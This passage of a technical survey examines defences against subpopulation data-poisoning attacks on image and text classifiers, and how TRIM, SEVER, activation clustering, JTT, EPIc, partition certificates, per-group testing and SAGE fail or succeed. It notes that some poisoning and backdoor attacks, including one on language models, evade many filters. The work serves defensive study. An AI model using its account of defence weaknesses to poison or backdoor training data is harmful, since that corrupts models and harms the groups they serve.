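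A reliable limit on the amount of poison also helps. If an attacker added at most 20 points, any group whose majority label leads by more than 20 had the same majority before the attack. A group with 20 or fewer training points can never pass this test, even if all its labels agree.

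## Defences that remove or reweight suspicious training data

A developer without trusted labels can still search the training data for suspicious examples and delete them or give them less weight. Many poisoning defences work this way, but they were designed for other attacks. Subpopulation attacks are hard to catch with these defences because only the labels of the poisoned inputs are wrong. A defence can check a label only by comparing it with others, which the attacker may also have planted.

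### TRIM and SEVER

TRIM, a defence from 2018 for linear regression, treats the points that the model fits worst as poison. The developer first guesses how many points are poisoned, say r out of n. TRIM then works as follows:

1. Train a model on all n points.
2. Compute the loss of every point under this model.
3. Keep the n − r points with the lowest losses and train a new model on them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the kept points stop changing or the developer runs out of time.

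Step 2 scores every point each time, so a point that TRIM drops by mistake can return in a later round.

Jagielski and colleagues show how TRIM can fail, using a logistic regression model and three synthetic groups of 20 points each. They added 30 mislabelled points to one group (α = 1.5). The model learned to favour the wrong label in that group, so the group's real points had the highest losses. TRIM therefore removed real points and kept poison, and the retrained model was even more biased towards the wrong label.

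A simple calculation shows when this happens. Suppose a model can't distinguish a group's members from one another, and gives each label a probability equal to its share of the group's training labels. If all the clean labels agree, the losses are:

Loss on a clean member = log(1 + α)

Loss on a poisoned member = log((1 + α)/α)

At α = 0.5, these come to 0.41 and 1.10, so TRIM removes the poison first. At α = 2, the two values swap, and TRIM removes the clean members first. TRIM therefore removes the poison first only when the correct label has a majority, and in that case this model would classify the group correctly without any defence. Real networks start to lose accuracy before the poison has a majority, so TRIM can help in some cases.

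SEVER scores points by their gradients instead of their losses. After each round of training, it finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and removes the points that lie furthest along it. It has the same weakness. With two classes, each clean member's gradient in the simple model above is α times as long as a poisoned member's, so at α = 2 the clean members look like the outliers.

Jagielski and colleagues tested both defences on clusters of UTKFace faces, training only the last layer of a VGG-16 model. They gave each defence the exact number of poisoned points, which a real developer wouldn't know, and ran it for at most five rounds. The table shows target damage in percentage points for the worst-hit groups.

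| α | Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Worst | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | Second | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 2 | Third | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 2 | Fourth | 24 | 26 | 18 |
| 2 | Average of four | 33.0 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
| 1 | Average of four | 19.0 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | Average of four | 13.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |

Jagielski and colleagues reasonably conclude that the defences are inconsistent, though both reduced the damage in most cases. At α = 2, TRIM removed all the damage to the worst-hit of the four groups and slightly increased it only in the fourth. The simple model predicts that TRIM should increase the damage in every group at this α, but correctly labelled faces outside the group may have stopped the trained model from fully adopting the wrong label.

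Some of the improvement may be due to chance, because the groups that lost the most in one training run would tend to lose less in a second run even without a defence. Without a defence, the worst group lost 16, 26 and 48 points here at the three poisoning rates, compared with 22.2, 22.2 and 55.6 in the main experiments, so repeating the attack can apparently change the result by several points. Retraining on the same poisoned data with no defence would show how much of the improvement came from TRIM and SEVER.

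TRIM did worse on film reviews. At α = 2, it didn't reduce the damage when the victim trained only the last block of BERT, and reduced it by about 8% when the victim trained the whole model.

### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Jagielski and colleagues also tested two backdoor defences that look for unusual activations inside the trained network. Activation clustering splits the activations of all training inputs that share a label into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the activations vary most, much as SEVER does with gradients, and removes the inputs that lie furthest along it.

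Both defences could in principle catch a mislabelled group. If an attacker labels 50 women's faces "male", their activations may still resemble those of other women's faces and stand out among those of men's faces. The table shows the results for the worst-hit group in each dataset, with damage in percentage points.

| Data | Defence | Poison found | Training data removed | Damage before | Damage after | Collateral damage |
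|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, α = 1 | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 | 3.8 |
| UTKFace, α = 1 | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 | 1.5 |
| IMDB, α = 2 | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 | 1.3 |
| IMDB, α = 2 | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 | 0.6 |

Activation clustering removed every poisoned face, but it also removed a quarter of the training set. The worst-hit groups for this model had about 50 training faces each, so the defence probably deleted around 1,800 faces to remove about 50 poisoned ones. Since no poison was left, the remaining 18.8 points of damage must have come from the missing clean faces or from chance variation in training.

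On film reviews, spectral signatures did no better than deleting reviews at random, which would remove about 15% of the poison along with 15% of the data. Activation clustering did a little better than random, but it lowered α only from 2 to about 1.6, assuming it removed clean members of the group at the same rate as other clean reviews.

### When minority examples look like poison

Few researchers have tested newer defences on this attack. The only such test from 2025 or 2026 appears to be in *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which evaluates a defence called EPIc. Chan and Tong left defences against their fairness attack to future work. Researchers have done more work on other kinds of poisoning, with discouraging results for filters. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on language models that survived 11 defences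 applied to the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues studied a conflict between making a model work for small groups and defending it against poisoning. A developer who wants the model to work for small groups may give extra weight to examples it finds hard, because many of them come from those groups. A developer who fears poisoning may delete much the same hard examples, because many of them could be poison.

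The main dataset was Waterbirds, which contains 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. Most birds appear on the matching background. Water birds on land are the smallest group, at about 1.2% of the images. The second, CelebA, has 162,770 training photographs of faces, and the task was to tell blond people from everyone else. Blond men make up 0.9% of the photographs.

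For the subpopulation attack, the researchers copied images from a large group that models learn easily, mislabelled the copies and added them as 2% of the training data. On Waterbirds, the copies must have been land birds on land, labelled as water birds. That group makes up about 72% of the data, so α was only about 0.03. The attacks from 2021 used values of 0.5 to 2 on groups that made up about 1% of the data.

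### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) is a way to improve accuracy on small groups without knowing which examples belong to them. The developer trains a first model with heavy regularisation, which keeps it from memorising exceptions, and selects the training examples it misclassifies. The developer then trains a second model on data in which the selected examples appear many times (100 for the Waterbirds dataset and 50 for CelebA).

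Under the subpopulation attack on Waterbirds, JTT selected 94.6% of the water birds on land, as intended. But it also selected 98.2% of the poisoned images, along with 38.7% of the land birds on water and 4.8% of the images from the large groups.

To measure the effect, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared JTT with two altered versions, one that amplified none of the poisoned images and one that amplified all of them. The table gives averages over three runs. Attack success is the drop in accuracy on the attacked group relative to a model trained on clean data, and worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

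| Version of JTT | Worst-group accuracy | Attack success | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison amplified | 82.3% | 0.8% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary | 61.6% | 31.4% | 66.0% |
| All poison amplified | 60.9% | 24.0% | 70.9% |

The attack barely worked until JTT amplified the poison. If JTT selected land birds on land at the same rate as other images from large groups, it raised the effective α from 0.03 to about 0.5. The attack seems to do more damage under ordinary JTT than when all the poison is amplified, but the difference is probably due to chance, because the two versions differ on fewer than 2% of the poisoned images.

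Overall accuracy fell by almost 25 points because the attack targeted most of the dataset, and any developer would notice a drop that large. The experiment therefore shows that JTT can amplify mislabelled examples, but not that it helps an attacker harm a small group unnoticed.

The CelebA results show how the harm depends on the amount of poison. The table compares JTT with standard training.

| Poison, share of data | Attack success, standard | Attack success, JTT | Worst-group accuracy, standard | Worst-group accuracy, JTT |
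|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 43.3% | 81.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 43.3% | 82.2% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% |
| 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 42.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 41.1% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 14.1% | 45.0% | 77.9% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 46.8% | 45.6% | 48.2% |

With 0.5% poison, JTT still doubled accuracy on the worst-served group but lowered it by 6.3% on the attacked group, a trade-off many developers would accept. With 2% poison, the benefit almost disappeared. AFR, another reweighting method, amplified a 1% attack less than JTT did, raising its effect from 5.3% with standard training to 14.4%.

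JTT might counteract an attack that targets a small group at a high α. Once the wrong label has a majority in the group, the first model would misclassify the clean members, and JTT would amplify those instead of the poison. TRIM makes the attack worse in these cases. Below α = 1, JTT would amplify the poison and TRIM would remove it. Neither method can determine whether a group's α is above or below 1, which is the ambiguity behind the impossibility theorem. Nobody seems to have tested JTT against a high-α attack on a small group.

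### What the losses reveal

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove a result about methods that use a model's loss to find minority examples. Let p be the average probability that the first model gives to the correct label on a group. With two classes, poisoned copies of the group have the opposite label, so the model gives their label an average probability of 1 − p.

Suppose the attacker copies the group with the highest p, which is the easiest for the model, and this p is higher than the average probability for poison made from any group. The attacker's poison then has a lower average probability, and so a higher loss, than the examples of every genuine group, including the minorities.

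The theorem turns this into a statement about single examples. Let d be the gap between the average probabilities for a genuine group and for the poison. If both have the same standard deviation σ and the two examples are independent, then:

Pr[genuine example has the lower loss] > (d² / (d² + 4σ²))²

For instance, if the averages are 45% for a minority group and 5% for the poison, and σ is 10 points, a random minority example has a lower loss than a random poisoned one more than 64% of the time.

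The theorem shows that poison tends to have higher loss than minority examples, although Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues interpret it as proof that loss can't separate the two. A method that amplifies the examples with the highest losses will therefore favour the poison, but a defence that deletes those examples would tend to delete the poison before the minorities. In practice, it is hard to decide when to stop deleting, since the developer doesn't know how much poison there is. The theorem also covers only poison copied from the easiest group, so it doesn't apply to most of the small groups in the 2021 experiments.

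### Deleting outliers with EPIc

EPIc repeatedly deletes training examples whose gradients are isolated, meaning that few other examples would change the model in a similar way. On Waterbirds, it eventually deleted nearly all the poison, but it deleted images of water birds on land at a similar rate, and the training set started with fewer than 60 of those.

The researchers again altered EPIc to isolate the effect. One version never deleted minority examples, and another deleted them as early as possible. The table shows the results under the subpopulation attack.

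| Version of EPIc | Worst-group accuracy | Attack success | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minorities protected | 59.1% | −0.3% | 94.6% |
| Ordinary | 55.3% | 0.2% | 94.2% |
| Minorities deleted early | 48.1% | −0.1% | 93.9% |

Deleting minority examples lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.8 points. With three runs and a standard deviation of about 3 points in each version, this could be chance. But ordinary EPIc also did worse than the protected version under the other attacks, by 3.2 and 6.7 points on Waterbirds and by 14.3 points on a tenth of CelebA, so the harm is probably real. Overall accuracy hardly changed in any comparison.

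The low attack success is weak evidence of how well EPIc stops a subpopulation attack. The same attack reached only 0.8% success when JTT left the poison unamplified, and almost none on CelebA with standard training, so it would probably have failed without EPIc too. A stronger test would use α = 1 or 2 on a compact cluster. The poison might then be harder to find, because dozens of similar inputs with the same wrong label would have similar gradients and so would no longer be isolated.

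Defences in federated learning can have the same side effect. One replaces the average of the clients' updates with the median of each parameter, so a few unusual clients can't change the model much. Compared with plain averaging, it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 23.7 points and raised overall accuracy by 0.2 points.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues then tried to combine the two approaches by using EPIc to flag possible poison and preventing JTT from amplifying the flagged examples. They tested this on a backdoor attack, not a subpopulation attack. Stopping EPIc early left enough poison for the attack to work, and running it longer also flagged the minority examples that JTT was supposed to amplify. Reducing the attack's success rate below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. A version that flagged only the poison stopped the attack and kept worst-group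 accuracy above 80%, so the combination failed because EPIc did not separate the poison from the minority examples.

### Certificates from partitioned training data

Certified defences don't try to find the poison. Instead, they limit how much influence any training example can have, and prove that a small attack can't change a given prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this in three steps:

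1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k partitions. The rule looks only at the example itself, so adding poison can't move other examples around.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each partition.
3. The models vote on each new input.

Adding or removing one training example changes one partition, and so at most one vote. Apart from a small adjustment for ties, the number of changes that can't alter the prediction is:

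Certificate = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If 35 of 50 models vote for "car", 10 for the runner-up and 5 for other classes, an attacker can't change the answer by adding or removing 12 or fewer training examples. This holds however the attacker made the poisoned examples, and the developer doesn't need to know which group is under attack.

Certificates for single inputs also give a guarantee for a group. After any attack of up to r examples:

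Accuracy on the group ≥ share of its members that the clean ensemble gets right with a certificate of at least r

Anyone with a labelled test set could calculate this for each group, but Levine and Feizi report it only for whole test sets.

An ensemble trained on 50 partitions of CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 70.2%, and half of the test images were both classified correctly and certified against the addition or removal of up to nine training images. This guarantee is far too small to cover the 2021 attacks by Jagielski and colleagues, who raised the error on one CIFAR-10 group to 74% with only 126 poisoned images, 14 times the certified number.

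Using more partitions doesn't solve the problem. With k partitions, a certificate can't exceed k/2 images, so resisting 126 poisoned images takes at least 252 partitions, each with about 200 of the 50,000 training images. With 250 partitions, clean accuracy fell to 55.7% and the median certificate to five images.

Partitioning especially hurts accuracy on small groups. If 180 images of a group are spread at random over 250 partitions, almost half of the partitions will contain none of them. The models trained on those partitions have to predict the group's label from other data. If the group is an exception to the general pattern, they will vote for the wrong label, and the ensemble may even certify it.

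Suppose a model classifies an input correctly only because of the m training examples from the input's subpopulation. Deleting those examples changes the prediction, so a certificate that covers deletions must be smaller than m and cannot cover an attack as large as the subpopulation itself.

In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) give a rule of thumb for estimating the most partitions a developer can use without losing accuracy: divide the size of the dataset by the number of examples needed to learn the task. The same reasoning should apply within a group. If a model needs ten examples to learn how a group of 180 differs from the rest, the limit is about 18 partitions, and the certificate is at most nine.

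Learning from fewer examples would raise these limits. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* reports that better data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of each image, doubled the certified robustness of partitioning on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on German traffic signs without lowering accuracy. Reducing the number of examples needed is hardest for a group whose labels can't be inferred from those of other groups.

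### Certificates against relabelling

The guarantees are much stronger against an attacker who can only change labels. Because the inputs can be trusted, every model can learn its features from the whole dataset without labels, and needs labels only for the last step of training. With 1,000 partitions, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certified robustness of 392 changed labels.

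This guarantee is large enough to matter for a group. If the 50,000 images form 100 equal clusters, an attacker has to relabel 251 of a cluster's 500 images to make most of its labels wrong. Even that many changes can't alter the prediction for a typical test image, because the models can predict its label from images in the same class but outside the cluster. The guarantee presumably covers fewer changes for unusual groups, and it doesn't cover the 2021 attack, which adds new images.

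Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, question whether so many partitions are necessary. Levine and Feizi's certificate assumes that one changed label is enough to flip a model's vote, whereas Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand. In one CIFAR-10 test, their median certificate was 219 changed labels with 10 partitions and 173 with 1,000. Both figures are below the 392 that Levine and Feizi had reported with a different base model, so using fewer partitions isn't better in general.

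A single model without partitions could still certify some CIFAR-10 images against 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set. Using few or no partitions could help small groups because each model sees more of their members, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues report results only for whole test sets. Their calculations are exact for infinitely wide networks but only approximate for real ones. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partitioning to graphs, where linked examples can affect one another.

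Research on simpler models suggests that averages hide differences between groups. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021) found a certification rate about 5% lower for Black men than for other demographic groups in one test. Random changes to COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, also overturned more predictions for Black people than for white people.

*Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) presents a method that lets the developer specify which group's labels might be wrong. In linear regression, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the inputs. To find the worst case for k wrong labels, the developer changes the k labels in the suspect group that can move the prediction furthest. For example, an employer could check whether a salary prediction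 would change if the training data understated the fair pay of up to k women by up to $2,000 each. The method doesn't require retraining, but it relies on the model being linear.

### Containing the damage to one group

Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, aim for a different guarantee, which is that corrupting one group's data should not harm other groups. The developer lists the groups in advance, and they may overlap. For a group with share γ in a dataset of n points, the guarantee is:

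γ × (change in the group's average prediction) ≤ (change in its number of positive labels)/n + (points added to or removed from it)/n + ε

Here ε is a small allowance for error. If the attacker adds nothing to a group, the group's average prediction can hardly change. Hu and colleagues achieve this by adjusting a trained model's predictions, and the adjustment didn't lower accuracy on census data.

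The guarantee does little for the group under attack. Suppose its clean labels are all negative and the attacker adds αγn positive points. Each added point counts in both of the first two terms, so dividing by γ gives:

Change in the group's average prediction ≤ 2α + ε/γ

At α = 0.5, the limit is already 1, which allows every prediction in the group to flip. The guarantee therefore limits collateral damage but not target damage. It is also weak for small groups that the attacker leaves alone, because ε is divided by the group's share of the data. With ε = 0.005, the average prediction for a group making up 1% of the data could change by 50 percentage points.

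## Detecting the damage with per-group tests and trusted data

A developer can detect the damage without finding the poisoned training data. A model that misclassifies green cars will do badly on any test with enough correctly labelled photographs of green cars, however the attacker made the poison. The carefully annotated validation set that Jagielski and colleagues recommend can detect the damage this way, but only if the developer knows which groups an attacker might choose.

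Testing by group is uncommon even where the groups are obvious. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI medical devices approved by the US regulator. The review found reporting on age groups for fewer than 19% of the devices and information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4%.

### How many test examples each group needs

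Suppose a developer tests 100 groups, a clean model is 90% accurate on each, and an attack lowers accuracy on one of them to 70%. With 20 test examples per group, the model gets about 6 wrong in the attacked group and 2 in each of the others. But with so many groups, a few of the others will have 5 or 6 errors by chance.

To keep the risk of any false alarm below 5%, the developer can divide 5% by the number of groups. With 100 groups, the test then flags a group only if a clean model would have at most a 0.0005 probability of making at least that many errors on it. The table shows how many errors this takes and how often the test catches attacks of different sizes.

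| Test examples per group | Errors needed for an alarm | Catches a drop to 80% | Catches a drop to 70% | Catches a drop to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 3% | 23% | 87% |
| 50 | 14 | 11% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 22 | 35% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Testing on 20 examples catches most of the severe attacks but misses more than three quarters of the 20-point drops. Lowering the threshold to 5 errors would catch 76% of those drops but raise about four false alarms each time the developer ran the test.

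The main burden of per-group testing is obtaining correct labels. A hundred groups with 100 examples each require 10,000 of them. Testing 1,000 groups of that size raises the error threshold only from 22 to 24, and the test still catches 92% of drops to 70% accuracy. A developer can therefore divide the same 10,000 examples into groups in ten different ways with little loss in detection. Rare groups are harder to test because a random sample of 10,000 contains only about ten members of a group that makes up 0.1% of the data, so the developer has to seek out more.

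The calculation also assumes that the developer knows how accurate a clean model would be on each group. Accuracy differs widely between groups even without an attack. Bissoto and colleagues' model for recognising enlarged hearts on chest X-rays was 80% accurate for patients with fluid in the lungs and about 95% for those with a collapsed lung. A low score may therefore mean that someone poisoned the group's training data, or only that the group is harder to classify.

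Clustering the training data may not separate poisoned examples from a genuine rare group. In a backdoor test by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, a clustering method called GEORGE put 98.5% of the poisoned images into one small cluster, along with 93.4% of the images of water birds on land, the rarest genuine group.

### When the validation labels are wrong too

Developers often create a validation set by setting aside part of the data they collected. If the attacker poisoned the source before the split, the validation set has the same mix of right and wrong labels as the training set. For a group whose honest labels all agree:

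Measured accuracy of a model that gets the whole group right = 1/(1 + α)

Measured accuracy of a model that gets the whole group wrong = α/(1 + α)

At α = 2, the good model scores 33% and the corrupted one 67%, so a developer who picks the higher-scoring model gets the corrupted one. Both scores are well below 90%, so the test would still flag the group, but the developer couldn't tell which labels were wrong. At α = 10, the corrupted model scores 91%, and the test doesn't flag the group. If the attacker can relabel every member of the group, the corrupted model scores 100%.

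Someone therefore has to label the validation set independently. This is easy for photographs, because anyone can see that a green car isn't a plane. It is harder for census records. Nobody can work out a person's income from the other columns, so the developer would need a second source, such as tax records.

### Searching for groups that nobody has named

Slice discovery methods look for groups on which a model does badly, without needing a list of groups to test. PlaneSpot, for example, takes a model's internal features for each test image, compresses them to two numbers, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the images using these numbers. It ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. These methods need labelled data that the model hasn't trained on because, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out, deep networks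 fit their training data almost perfectly.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) ran the test that most resembles a subpopulation attack in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. They mislabelled every training and validation image in certain groups, trained a model, and applied four blindspot discovery methods to correctly labelled test images. The table shows the share of corrupted groups that each method found.

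| Method | Synthetic images of shapes | Photographs (COCO) |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

The results on photographs were much worse, even though the scoring was more lenient. All four methods did worse when the model had several corrupted groups, often because they merged two groups into one. Most also performed poorly on rarer groups. Real attacks could be harder to find, because the models in the synthetic test misclassified almost every member of the corrupted groups, whereas the 2021 attacks left part of each group correctly classified.

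Newer results on groups that models find naturally difficult are also mixed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) checked the ten most typical images in the cluster that best matched each known problem group in Waterbirds. With an ordinary network, 53% of these images belonged to the right group for Domino, 34% for GEORGE, and 5% for both Spotlight and plain k-means. Across Domino's whole cluster, only 5% of images did. CB-SLICE scored 78% to 83%, but it works only with models that first predict human-annotated concepts, such as the features of a bird's body.

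Bissoto and colleagues are more optimistic. They divided 22,281 test X-rays into 15 clusters, and the model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across them, a wider range than across groups defined by patient and image records. But the clustering used the model's own predictions. In the worst cluster, the model called nearly every heart enlarged, so its accuracy was about the share of those patients who had the condition.

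Positive predictions were also typical of the two next-worst clusters. Without the three worst clusters, accuracy ranged from 83% to 92%, a narrower range than across the recorded groups. The share of enlarged hearts that the model detected still varied more across the remaining clusters (10% to 50%) than across the recorded groups (39% to 60%), though clustering by prediction could cause this too.

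### From a cluster to a confirmed problem

After finding a suspicious cluster, someone has to work out what its members have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed clusters of photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where the model was failing. The researchers then collected new photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the object in general.

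By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's clusters were correct, as were 49% of those based on PlaneSpot's. Students who saw a random selection of the model's errors were right 35% of the time. Clusters that looked coherent were no more likely to lead to a correct description. Three students saw each cluster, and for three quarters of the clusters they didn't all agree on what it showed.

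Because these methods search for errors, a coherent cluster can be misleading. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90% accurate on photographs of zebras with people. A discovery method could return only the 10% that the model gets wrong, which would make the model appear to fail on the whole group.

One safeguard is to choose suspicious groups using half of the test data, then measure their error rates again on the other half. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) simulated a procedure like this in *Measurement Under Selection* and found that it needed large effects or large samples. With 75 examples in each half, it confirmed a true gap of 15 points only about 10% of the time. The gap had to reach 36 or 37 points for the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time, even though the affected group made up half of the data.

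### When the defender's clusters differ from the attacker's

None of these evaluations used groups found with ClusterMatch. A developer could imitate ClusterMatch by clustering a trusted test set and checking every cluster. But the clusters probably wouldn't match the attacker's exactly, because different networks seem to group images differently.

A mismatch dilutes the damage. If a share s of the developer's cluster belongs to the attacked group, and the attack doesn't affect the rest:

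Drop in the cluster's accuracy = s × target damage

Suppose the target damage is 60 points. If a third of a cluster's members belong to the attacked group, the cluster loses 20 points, which the test with 100 examples detects 97% of the time. If the attacked group is instead spread evenly over ten clusters, each the same size as the group, each cluster loses 6 points and has about a 7% chance of raising an alarm. At least one cluster would raise an alarm about half the time, but nine tenths of that cluster's members would be unaffected, so the developer might not recognise the attacked group.

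The developer also has to choose which network's features to cluster. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied a backdoor attack that changes 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and leaves the training images untouched. They scored each image by how many of its nearest neighbours had a different label. In one test using features from a network trained on the poisoned labels, a poisoned image scored higher than a clean one only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. With features from DINOv2, a public network not trained on those labels, the figure was 97%.

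This is a good reason to cluster in features that the poison couldn't have influenced. The neighbour check would still fail against many subpopulation attacks. In Dey and Islam's test, the attack relabelled 1,416 of the 5,000 dogs, so most of a dog's neighbours still had correct labels. But in a compact group at α = 2, two thirds of the neighbours have the wrong label, so the check would flag the correctly labelled images.

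### Cleaning the training data with verified examples

Trusted examples can also help a developer remove poison before training. Many defences that do this start with a set of examples that the developer believes to be clean, usually 100 to 10,000 of them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite tests in which five such defences failed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned.

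SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a much smaller set that includes known poison. For CIFAR-10, it has 22 verified images, made up of two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. The method works as follows:

1. The developer trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together.
2. The network converts every training image and every verified image into a list of features.
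3. Each training image gets a score between 0 and 1, and the developer deletes those that score 0.5 or more.

The score is a weighted average over the verified images:

Score = (total weight of the verified poisoned images) / (total weight of all verified images)

The weight of a verified image grows exponentially with its similarity to the image being scored. If the two poisoned images have a total weight of 11 and the 20 clean ones have a total weight of 9, the score is 0.55 and the developer deletes the scored image.

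Han and colleagues tested SAGE on three targeted attacks without a trigger and four backdoor attacks. In the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and deleted no more than 2% of the training data. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence. On TinyImageNet, it found about half of the poisoned images and cut one attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Cleaning the data reduced the backdoor attacks' success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

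None of the seven attacks targeted a natural group or changed a label. They all slightly altered the images, which gave SAGE something to detect. SAGE calculates its score from the image alone, so a green car labelled "plane" gets the same score as an identical green car labelled "car". Against a label-flipping attack, it would tend to delete both the poisoned and the clean members of the group, or keep both. Comparing each image only with verified images that have the same label might solve this, but Han and colleagues didn't test that version.

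The figure of 22 also doesn't include the work of finding two poisoned images. When poison makes up 1% of the data, as in these tests, someone who checks images at random and recognizes every poisoned one must check about 200 on average to find two. For the 2021 attack that added 126 images to 25,000, the average is about 400.

Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were unchanged, the kind of attack SAGE targets. A wrong label on a photograph is much easier to see, so random inspection may work better against subpopulation attacks. But it would also turn up ordinary labelling mistakes, so a few wrong labels don't prove that anyone attacked the data.

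### Why verified labels protect only the groups they cover

In the two-worlds argument, verifying a label from the group itself can show whether the group's suspicious labels are genuine or planted. Unless a common rule links the groups, verifying a label from another group doesn't help, because that label is the same in both worlds.

The distribution of the verified examples therefore matters as much as their number. Han and colleagues found this for classes. When they chose the clean examples at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of a few hundred. For groups, the chance that v randomly chosen examples include no member of a group with share γ is:

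Chance of missing the group = (1 − γ)^v

If the data consists of 100 equal groups, a random sample of 20 examples misses an average of 82 groups, a sample of 100 misses 37, and a sample of 500 misses fewer than one. But a sample of 500 still has a 61% chance of missing any particular group that makes up 0.1% of the data. Collecting a few examples from every group would take far fewer labels, but only a developer with a list of the groups can do that.
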